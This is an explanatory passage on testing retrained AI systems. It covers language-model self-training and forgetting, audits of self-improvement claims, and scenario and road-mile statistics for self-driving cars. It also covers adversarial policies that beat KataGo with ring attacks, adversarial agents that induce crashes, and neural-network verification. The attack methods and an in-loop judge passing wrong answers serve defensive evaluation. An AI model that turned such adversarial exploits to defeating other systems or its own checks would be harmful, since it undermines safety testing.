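The table shows results on 60 recent AIME competition problems. Of these, 22 were rarely solved, meaning the untrained model got them right at most five times in 1,408 attempts. All versions practised on the same stream of other problems. The last trained version uses the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, which is closer to how *TTRL* works.

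| Source of the training signal | Runs | Change in accuracy | Rarely solved problems improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside teacher | 3 | +13.0 to +15.8 points | 8 to 11 |
| Majority vote | 3 | −1.5 to +3.3 points | 0 to 2 |
| Answer key | 1 | +1.8 points | 2 |
| Majority vote as reward | 1 | +1.6 points | 1 |
| None (frozen control) | 11 | – | 0 |

The teacher raised accuracy much more overall, so it might have improved more of the rarely solved problems only because it improved more problems of every kind. Xu and colleagues tested this with a statistical model, and the teacher still had a clear additional effect on those problems. The result was inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Across all the runs, the teacher improved five of them and the self-trained versions together improved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

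To measure losses, the researchers needed problems that the model could plausibly lose. They chose 1,163 that it solved roughly half the time.

| Version | Gained | Lost | Ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 149 | 106 | 0.71 | 55.0% to 60.6% |
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 | 0.61 | 55.0% to 59.0% |
| Frozen control (median) | 10 | 8 | – | – |

Self-training caused the model to lose at least eleven times as many solved problems as would be expected from noise alone, even though the average rose by 4 to 6 points. More than half of the losses in each trained version were larger than 23.4 points, and no problem's success rate moved by more than that in 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself. These counts don't measure how much a model forgets in ordinary use, because problems with success rates near 50% switch most easily from solved to unsolved. On the more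 typical set of 200 problems, one version lost one problem and the other lost two.

The version with the outside teacher picked up the teacher's long-winded style, and after one round 65.3% of its answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion, up from 16.5%. It appeared to lose 177 problems, more than any other version, but accuracy among the answers it finished rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. An auditor who had not recorded answer lengths would have concluded that the most effective method did the most damage. Xu and colleagues excluded this version's losses because so many of its answers were cut off.

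The outcome also depended on chance during training. When the researchers repeated majority-vote training with different random seeds and scored each run on the same 175 problems, the ratios were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, a net gain in one run and a net loss in the other two. When they trained with the answer key instead, all three ratios were between 0.45 and 0.74.

Reinforcement learning on the majority vote was even less stable. On the AIME problems, all three runs collapsed into endless repetition. In one of them, the share of correct majority votes, which served as the training labels, rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the first and second rounds, while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. An engineer who checked only the accuracy of the labels would have missed the collapse.

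All of these results come from one model, trained on mathematics problems with small LoRA additions for about 270 steps. They don't show what a longer run would do, or how many skills a driving policy loses when its developer retrains it.

### New ability or sharpening

Researchers disagree about whether self-training adds new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably, which they call sharpening. The answer matters for tracing where an ability came from. If the base model already solved a type of problem once in 50 attempts, the ability came from its earlier training, and self-training only made the model succeed more often.

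The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, both models would almost certainly solve A, but the old model would solve B 92% of the time and the new model would never solve it, so average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

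Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a milder version of this in a model with 4 billion weights. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, the two models scored about the same, at 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. They also cite a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues that reported the same pattern.

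To find the source of the gain, they then let the base model write the answers and inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The trained model also writes "Wait" far more often. But forcing the base model to write it by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the benefit evidently depends on choosing the right token at the right point in the answer.

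This result doesn't prove sharpening, because the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model did. It led the base model by about the same margin, but that lead could be due to chance. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understates the value of what it learned. Training also made its answers less varied, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning created new ways of reasoning.

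*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides more evidence for sharpening. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a smaller model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts. This is unsurprising because it was already right on 23.5% of single attempts, and some of the 29 may have gone from wrong to right by chance. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

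Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why ordinary reinforcement learning might get stuck. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so a problem on which every attempt fails has no effect on the reward-driven part of the update.

Their remedy is to find problems that the model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts, show it worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resume reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 across five models averaged 9.8 points higher than in the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points lower. This is good evidence that such training can extend what a model solves in practice. But the worked solutions came from a teacher, so the result agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that outside help lets a model solve problems that self-training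 doesn't. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities, and none of the experiments described here ran long enough to rule that out.

Sampling can't settle the whole dispute, because 128 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below 2.3%, not that it is zero. The sharpening account also fits pretrained language models, which start with a lot of mathematical ability, better than it fits Gigaflow's policy, which learned to drive without any human recordings. Sampling an untrained network would not produce a competent drive across town.

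### The evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement

Many developers make the stronger claim that their systems improve themselves repeatedly or become better at improving. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews the evidence in 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. An AI assistant did most of the first reading. A person independently read a random sample, and a third reader settled the disagreements, siding with the person in 174 of 177 cases. The sample's figures are therefore more trustworthy, but they are less precise because the sample covers fewer studies. They also include some studies that don't describe their own system as recursive self-improvement.

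| What the study reported | All 90 studies | Checked sample of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| A test on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 60% | 41% |
| A comparison with the same computing budget | 37% | 34% |
| At least two full runs, each with a separate test of the result | 22% | 14% |
| A null control | 19% | 28% |

In 66 of the 90 studies, the researchers reported a single run or didn't state how many runs they did. In 26 of the studies, they claimed a better improvement procedure, but they compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget in only 4 of those.

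A null control is a run of the whole loop in which real improvement is impossible, for example because the feedback is shuffled. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate what such a run would look like. Suppose a loop tests 99 proposed changes, none of which helps, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. With purely random scores, the i-th score is a new record with probability 1/i, so the expected number of accepted changes is

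1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and follow a bell curve, the final score will be about 5 points above the first. A graph of this run would show steady progress, but testing the final system on new tasks would, on average, show no gain.

The reviewers recorded which kind of grader each study used for its final test, but not whether that grader was independent of the judge inside the training loop. Of the 90 studies, 57 relied on running code, a simulator or known answers. Nineteen mixed several kinds of grader, four used only a model from another family, one used only human raters, and nine had no test beyond the tasks used in development. A model from another family is not necessarily independent. In one self-play experiment described in the review, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%, and judges from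 other families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

The review covers only papers that use the phrase or a close variant, and researchers may have run controls they didn't report. When a paper reports no control, the system may still have improved, but readers can't tell how much of the reported gain came from selection or luck.

### Checking a retrained system scenario by scenario

The same methods can be applied to a driving policy. Suppose a company retrains its policy so that it no longer passes stopped school buses, a fault that Waymo has had to correct. Engineers can check what else changed as follows:

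1. Choose the scenarios, the definition of failure and the number of runs before looking at any results. Leave out scenarios that served in training or in choosing the checkpoint.
2. Put the old version through the whole test several times. Treat one of these tests as if it were the new version, and count the changes that appear.
3. Run the new version many times in each scenario, with small random differences in traffic and starting position. Record runs that time out as well as collisions.
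4. Compare the versions in each scenario separately, looking for losses as well as gains.
5. Correct for the number of scenarios.
6. Run the suspicious scenarios again with both versions, and judge them on the new runs alone.

The second step is the frozen control, which means repeatedly testing the untrained model. One repeat is not enough. When Xu and colleagues estimated their 5.8% false expansion rate from only four of these tests, the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four they used. They needed nine tests to get reliably within two percentage points.

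For the fourth and fifth steps, suppose there are 1,000 scenarios. In one of them, the old version had no collisions in 1,000 runs and the new version had three in 200. If nothing had changed, the probability that all three collisions would fall among the new version's runs is about 0.0046. This is the scenario's p-value. It is well below a threshold of 0.05, but across 1,000 scenarios that threshold could flag as many as 50 in a system that hadn't changed.

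In a common correction, the engineers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/1,000, and flag the first k scenarios. On average, only about 5% of the flagged scenarios should be false alarms. If only one scenario had got worse, its p-value would have to be below 0.00005, which would take six collisions in the 200 runs instead of three.

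That is a high bar for a safety problem, which is why the sixth step matters. The engineers can use the loose threshold to pick out perhaps 50 suspicious scenarios, then run each several thousand more times. If the new version really collides in 1.5% of runs, 2,000 more runs should produce about 30 collisions, which is too many to mistake for noise.

The number of training runs depends on what the company wants to claim. To claim that its training method is safe, it would have to retrain with at least three random seeds, as Xu and colleagues recommend, and test each resulting model. To release one version, it needs to test only the checkpoint that will go into the cars, but a later checkpoint from the same method would need the full test again.

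## Testing by simulation, failure search and road miles

Comparing two checkpoints on a chosen set of scenarios shows which does better on them, but not how often the car will crash on public roads, where the scenarios aren't chosen. The most direct way to find out is to drive on public roads and count the crashes, but serious crashes are so rare that this takes an enormous number of miles.

Suppose fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). A fleet that has driven n miles without a fatal crash can claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below r once this chance is down to 5%. That gives

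n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to cover such distances, so test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

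The calculation treats the car as a complete unknown. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in the car beforehand. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that their car matches the human fatality rate and a 10% chance that it is ten times as dangerous. After only 10 million miles without a death, they can be 96% sure that it matches the human rate. But if they had started at 50%, they would be only 73% sure after the same miles, so the result depends heavily on how well they can justify their starting confidence.

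### Miles driven by an earlier version

Retraining makes the problem harder, because an earlier version of the system may have driven most of the miles. Suppose version 1 drove 250 million miles without a death, and version 2 has driven 25 million, also without one. If all the miles count equally, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about the same as the human rate. If only version 2's miles count, the limit is 12 deaths per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate.

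There is a middle position if engineers have good reason to believe that the new version is at most k times as dangerous as the old one. If version 2's rate is r, version 1's was at least r/k. The chance that neither version had a death is then at most

e^(−r(N₂ + N₁/k)),

where N₁ and N₂ are the miles each version drove. Each old mile therefore counts as 1/k of a new one. With k = 2, the fleet has the equivalent of 150 million miles, and the limit is 2 deaths per 100 million.

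The value of k has to come from tests other than the road miles, such as comparing the versions scenario by scenario. Those tests would have to cover every kind of situation that contributes much to the death rate.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most published evidence of this kind. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities, so it compares less severe crashes instead.

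Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes in the same counties, excluding those on freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes.

The published rates and reductions imply roughly the following counts. The intervals treat crashes as independent random events and the benchmark as exact.

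| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo plots its own 95% intervals, calculated with standard exact methods for counts, but these account only for chance. The injury benchmark also includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily put an interval on that estimate. Without any correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The serious-injury figure depends on police reports, and a crash is listed as "unknown" if Waymo hasn't obtained its report. Because the count is only 3, two missing cases would change it noticeably, although 5 crashes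 would still be 91% below the benchmark.

The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Comparing Waymo with it tests whether replacing average local driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, which is an easier standard to meet than that of a sober, attentive driver. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, while front-to-rear crashes were 48% below it. The front-to-rear figure includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

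The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers, such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent check in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers.

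IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The rate of all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. This doesn't contradict the 35% figure, because the two cover different years and kinds of crash, but the measured reduction depends heavily on what researchers count.

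IIHS was more critical of the data. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. The institute's president said the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

Waymo pools all its software versions in these figures because splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics. This matters more for rarer outcomes. Suppose the current version has driven 20 million miles, which takes the fleet a matter of weeks. At Waymo's average rate, it would have had about 13 injury crashes, compared with 75 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be chance. But human drivers would have had only about four crashes with serious injuries over that distance. Having none would be just enough to show that the new version was an improvement, and a single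 such crash would leave the result inconclusive. Retraining every few months therefore leaves enough time to check a version's record on minor injuries, but not on deaths.

### Making rare events common

Engineers can make dangerous situations happen in every other simulator run instead of waiting for them, as long as they correct for the added frequency when they estimate the crash rate.

The usual correction is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x on real roads, and q(x) the probability with which the engineers choose to simulate it. After N runs, the estimated failure rate is

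(1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ended in a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure in a situation that the engineers simulated 500 times too often counts for only 1/500.

Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in one of every 1,000 roundabout entries. The policy collides in 10% of those cases and never otherwise, so its true collision rate is 1 in 10,000. A thousand ordinary simulations would most likely contain no collisions. If the engineers make the driver brake hard in half the runs, they should see about 50 collisions, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 500,000 runs to be as precise.

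The estimate is accurate only if p is. If drivers brake hard in one of every 500 entries, the true rate is twice the estimate. Running more simulations will not reveal this error, so the engineers have to determine p from road data. They also have to choose q carefully. A single collision in a run without hard braking would have a weight of about 2 and make the estimate 21 times as large. If q excludes a situation, such as a cyclist riding the wrong way, the estimate will omit every collision that situation causes.

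Engineers can let a program find a good q. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure, 2022) describes several methods. The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts q towards situations that turned out to be dangerous. Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into less rare steps. For example, if the time left before a collision falls below four seconds in 10% of runs, below two seconds in 10% of those, and below one second in 10% of those, the probability of the last event is 1 in 1,000. The program can concentrate on each step in turn instead of waiting for a run that happens to pass all three.

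A more aggressive approach is to train another driver to cause crashes. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* describes this in a highway simulation. The adversary's reward encouraged it to drive well and also guided it towards a collision with the tested car. Without the reward for driving well, it might simply ram the tested car, which would reveal little about how that car drives. The trained adversary caused significantly more collisions than a random baseline. The researchers then trained the tested car further against these attacks, and it learned to avoid them.

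*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) used a similar design and froze the tested car's weights while the adversary learned. After 101 training episodes, the adversary could lead the tested cars into errors, whether it was rewarded for causing collisions or for making the cars leave the road.

An adversary finds failures efficiently, but the share of its attacks that succeed is not a crash rate, because nobody knows how often real drivers would behave that way. Some attacks may also cause crashes that no driver could avoid. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a learned model of traffic to keep the other vehicles' behaviour plausible, and requires each scenario to have a safe way through.

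### Whether the simulator is right

All of these methods measure how the car drives in the simulator. Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, has proposed a way to check whether it drives the same way on the road. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes a paired test:

1. Record a real drive, including the other vehicles, the weather and the road surface.
2. Rebuild the scene in the simulator.
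3. Let the same software release drive through the rebuilt scene, with the other vehicles reacting to it.
4. Compare the simulated path with the real one.

The realism score is (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100. Urtasun, who leads Waabi, reports that its simulator scored 99.7%.

The pairing improves on comparing overall statistics. As Urtasun points out, a truck might brake hard for falsely detected pedestrians in the simulator and equally often for scraps of tyre on the highway. The totals would match even though the simulator got every individual case wrong.

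The 99.7% is harder to interpret. It is Waabi's own figure, and Urtasun doesn't state how many scenes it covers or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds could be off by an average of 1.5 metres and still score 99.7%. An error of that size hardly matters on an empty highway but could decide whether the truck hits a cyclist. Waabi also describes the score as an average, and 99 perfect scenes and one that scored 70% would average 99.7%. Urtasun's five published examples score between 99.0% and 99.8%, but all show lane changes or merging, and none shows an emergency.

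A paired test also needs a real drive to compare with. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* explains that Waabi rewinds a recording of one of its trucks to a chosen moment and lets the simulator continue from there. This works for anything the trucks have encountered, but they haven't had the crashes that matter most.

This difficulty is greater for Waymo's World Model, the simulator built on Genie 3. Waymo has shown examples of scenes the model can generate, but does not appear to have published a paired-test score for it. Waymo could not run a paired test for a tornado or an elephant on the road unless one of its cars had encountered one.

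Independent measurements are hard to make because an outsider would need to run the same software release in both a real vehicle and the company's simulator. Researchers can more easily compare two simulators. For example, the Tartu policies' initial failure in CARLA means at least one of the two simulators incorrectly modeled how a car responds to its controls. Agreement between simulators would be weaker evidence, since both could contain the same error.

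A company with a large fleet can also publish its simulator's predictions before a release and compare them with what happens. Suppose the simulator predicts 5 injury crashes in a new version's first 20 million miles, and the fleet has 13. If the prediction were right, the chance of 13 or more would be about 0.2%, so the simulator would almost certainly be underestimating the crash rate. Waymo already describes its crash statistics as a check on the process it uses to approve releases, but it compares them with those of human drivers, not with a published prediction.

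### How superhuman Go programs lost to weak players

Testing in a perfect simulator can miss a systematic flaw, even when the system's average record is excellent. Go is the clearest example. Its board and rules are the same in training and in use, so the simulation is exact.

KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It couldn't read KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

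The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, or looking ahead at possible moves. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

So they trained another, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured all of it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but not enough to stop the attack. In the table, a visit is roughly one position that KataGo examines before it moves.

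| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the second adversary |
|---|---|
| None, with the passing fix | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing fix | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move, even on expensive home computers. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

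People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He won more than 90% of the games, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players later used the method against several other leading programs.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and studied its analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. Ordinary games almost never led to the positions in which KataGo fails, so even a very large number of them provided little evidence about how it plays in those positions.

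Road miles have the same limitation. A car that misreads one unusual arrangement of traffic cones can have an excellent record until a city starts using that arrangement. Then every car with the same weights may fail in the same way, but the confidence intervals above assume that crashes are independent. The comparison with Go is limited, because the adversary could consult KataGo's network as often as it liked and searched only for a way to win, while other drivers mostly try to avoid a crash.

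### How far the defences helped

KataGo's developer changed its self-play training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a later version of KataGo that searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits.

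Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the flaw.

| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against new attacks |
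|---|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions (December 2023 version) | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Beat the adversary from the previous round over 95% of the time at 256 visits | Lost 81% at 512 visits and, to a different adversary, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

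The adversary that won 81% of games had trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the program it beat. It had not taken part in the nine rounds, yet it found another version of the ring attack. The variants look nearly the same to people and are about equally easy for them to stop. KataGo had evidently learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general idea.

The defences still helped somewhat. Against the program from the nine rounds, the same method of attack levelled off at a 4% win rate when that program searched 4,096 visits, and attacks generally took more computing. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Finding the attacks takes more computing, 18 times as much as the defence in the nine rounds.

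The vision transformer also failed, so the old network design cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that always plays an opponent with its own blind spots is unlikely to discover them. They have not proved this, but they suggest training against a varied population of opponents as one possible remedy.

These results are a reason for caution about the highway studies in which retraining stopped the adversary from causing collisions. The drop in collisions shows that the car can handle that fixed adversary. To find out whether it is safer in general, the researchers would have to train a new adversary against the retrained car.

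### Training on the failures that testing finds

Once engineers have a collection of failures, the obvious next step is to train on them. The system that Dagdanov and colleagues built in 2022 does this automatically for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. It has four steps:

1. Train a policy with PPO in a simulator.
2. Search for scenarios in which the time left before a collision becomes dangerously short.
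3. Store the scenarios from the search in a library.
4. Continue training, with half of the scenarios drawn from the library, and return to step 2.

The library gives more weight to recent searches. After three searches, the newest supplies half of the library's share, the second a third and the oldest a sixth. The policy therefore practises mostly on its current weaknesses but still sees some old ones, which should make it less likely to forget how to handle them.

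Dagdanov and colleagues report that repeating the loop significantly reduced collisions in simulation, but the task was very simple. The road was straight, the car couldn't steer, and four numbers described each scenario: the two cars' starting speeds, the distance between them and the target speed of the car ahead. A search can cover such a small set of scenarios fairly thoroughly, but not everything that could happen on a city street.

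In more complicated traffic, this kind of training can go wrong in at least two ways. *SPHINX* (2026) warns that a policy may improve on a narrow set of generated cases while the underlying weakness remains, as happened with KataGo's rings. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on scenarios with no safe way out made a car complete fewer of its trips and drive less efficiently in normal traffic. A car trained on collisions it can't avoid may learn only that driving is dangerous, and then hesitate everywhere.

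To detect either problem, engineers need to test the car on failures they set aside before training. Suppose a search finds 1,000 collisions, and they train on 800 and hold out 200. The retrained car avoids 780 of the 800, or 97.5%, but only 90 of the 200, or 45%. The 45% figure is the better estimate of how the car will do in similar situations that the search missed.

Even 45% may overstate the benefit of retraining, because some of the original collisions were partly bad luck. Testers should therefore rerun the old version, unchanged, on the held-out scenarios as a control. If it now avoids 30% of them, retraining accounts for only 15 of the 45 percentage points.

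How engineers divide the failures between training and testing also matters. If a program generated 20 variants of one near miss, and 16 went into training and 4 into the test, the car could pass the test by remembering that near miss. All 20 should go into either training or the test. A stricter test holds out a whole type of failure, such as every collision involving a motorcycle, or uses failures that a different search method found.

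Held-out failures all come from situations in which the old version crashed, so they can't reveal situations that only the new version handles badly. Engineers also need to run a fresh search for failures in the new version, as in the final test of the nine rounds, and a set of ordinary drives to check that normal driving hasn't got worse.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable as engineers reuse it. Suppose they train 20 versions that would all avoid 45% of such collisions in the long run, and release the one that scores best on the 200 held-out scenarios. That version will score about 52% on average, and the extra 7 percentage points are luck. To measure it properly, the engineers need a second held-out set that played no part in the choice. A fleet can keep supplying data for new sets. For example, engineers can train on events up to the end of June and test on those from July. Once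 July's events go into training, the next test has to use events from August.

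## Proofs and onboard checks that limit a learned driver

Testing can cover only a limited number of situations, and KataGo still had flaws after an enormous number of ordinary games. Formal verification proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tried. An onboard check inspects each path the network plans and blocks the unsafe ones, without changing the network. Neither method requires knowing what rule the network has learned.

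### Bounding a network's output

A verifier passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, two calculations bound the output for infinitely many inputs: the smallest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

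The bounds loosen in the next layer. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), which ranges from 0.9 to 1.5, and the network's output is the second neuron minus the first. These ranges alone put the output anywhere from 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. But the first neuron reaches 1.1 only when x₁ is 0.6, and the second falls to 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.4, so the two can't happen together. The true output is (2x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If safety requires a positive output, this network is safe, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. More layers usually loosen the bounds further, until they can't be used to prove anything.

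Branching tightens these bounds. If the verifier splits the range of x₁ into quarters and bounds each one separately, the output is at least 0.1 in all four, which proves the property. But splitting soon takes too much computation, because quartering five inputs already gives 4⁵ = 1,024 pieces, and even a small image has thousands of inputs.

Verifiers can also branch on neurons. A ReLU neuron either passes its value on or outputs 0, and once the verifier assumes one case for every neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to bound exactly. Because n undecided neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, the best programs also carry formulas such as 2x₁ − x₂ from layer to layer, along with the ranges. In the example, this gives the exact answer without branching.

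### Proofs about an aircraft's advice

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked whether these networks ever give advice they shouldn't.

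Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The table shows some of the properties the researchers tried to prove.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft directly ahead | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
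| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Keep the score for "clear of conflict" within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation, after a weak left turn | Advise "clear of conflict" or another weak left | Counterexample found in the one network tested |

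Treating every neuron as undecided would give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check. The program ruled out most of them early and needed about 52,000 splits to prove one of the properties for 42 networks. The 41 proofs about distant aircraft still took more than four days of computing in total.

The counterexample confirmed a fault that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. But retraining changes the weights, so every earlier proof about that network would have to be run again.

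Another property was itself wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and slow, and 35 networks violated it. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The proofs also cover only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision.

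### What verifiers can handle now

Verification has become much faster since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 programs on up to 3,618 problems. Three of the programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, within a time limit of less than two minutes per problem. Faster hardware probably accounts for part of the improvement.

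Networks that process images are still difficult to verify. Within the time limit, the best program settled 80% of 200 problems about networks that sort small photos into 100 classes and have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. The problems' designers had removed the easiest ones beforehand. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, about 1% as many as the driving model Alpamayo 1.5.

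The properties are also narrow. In one set of 100 problems, a program must determine whether a network still recognizes an indoor object after the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car travelling at 20 m/s covers in half a microsecond. The best programs settled 99 of these problems.

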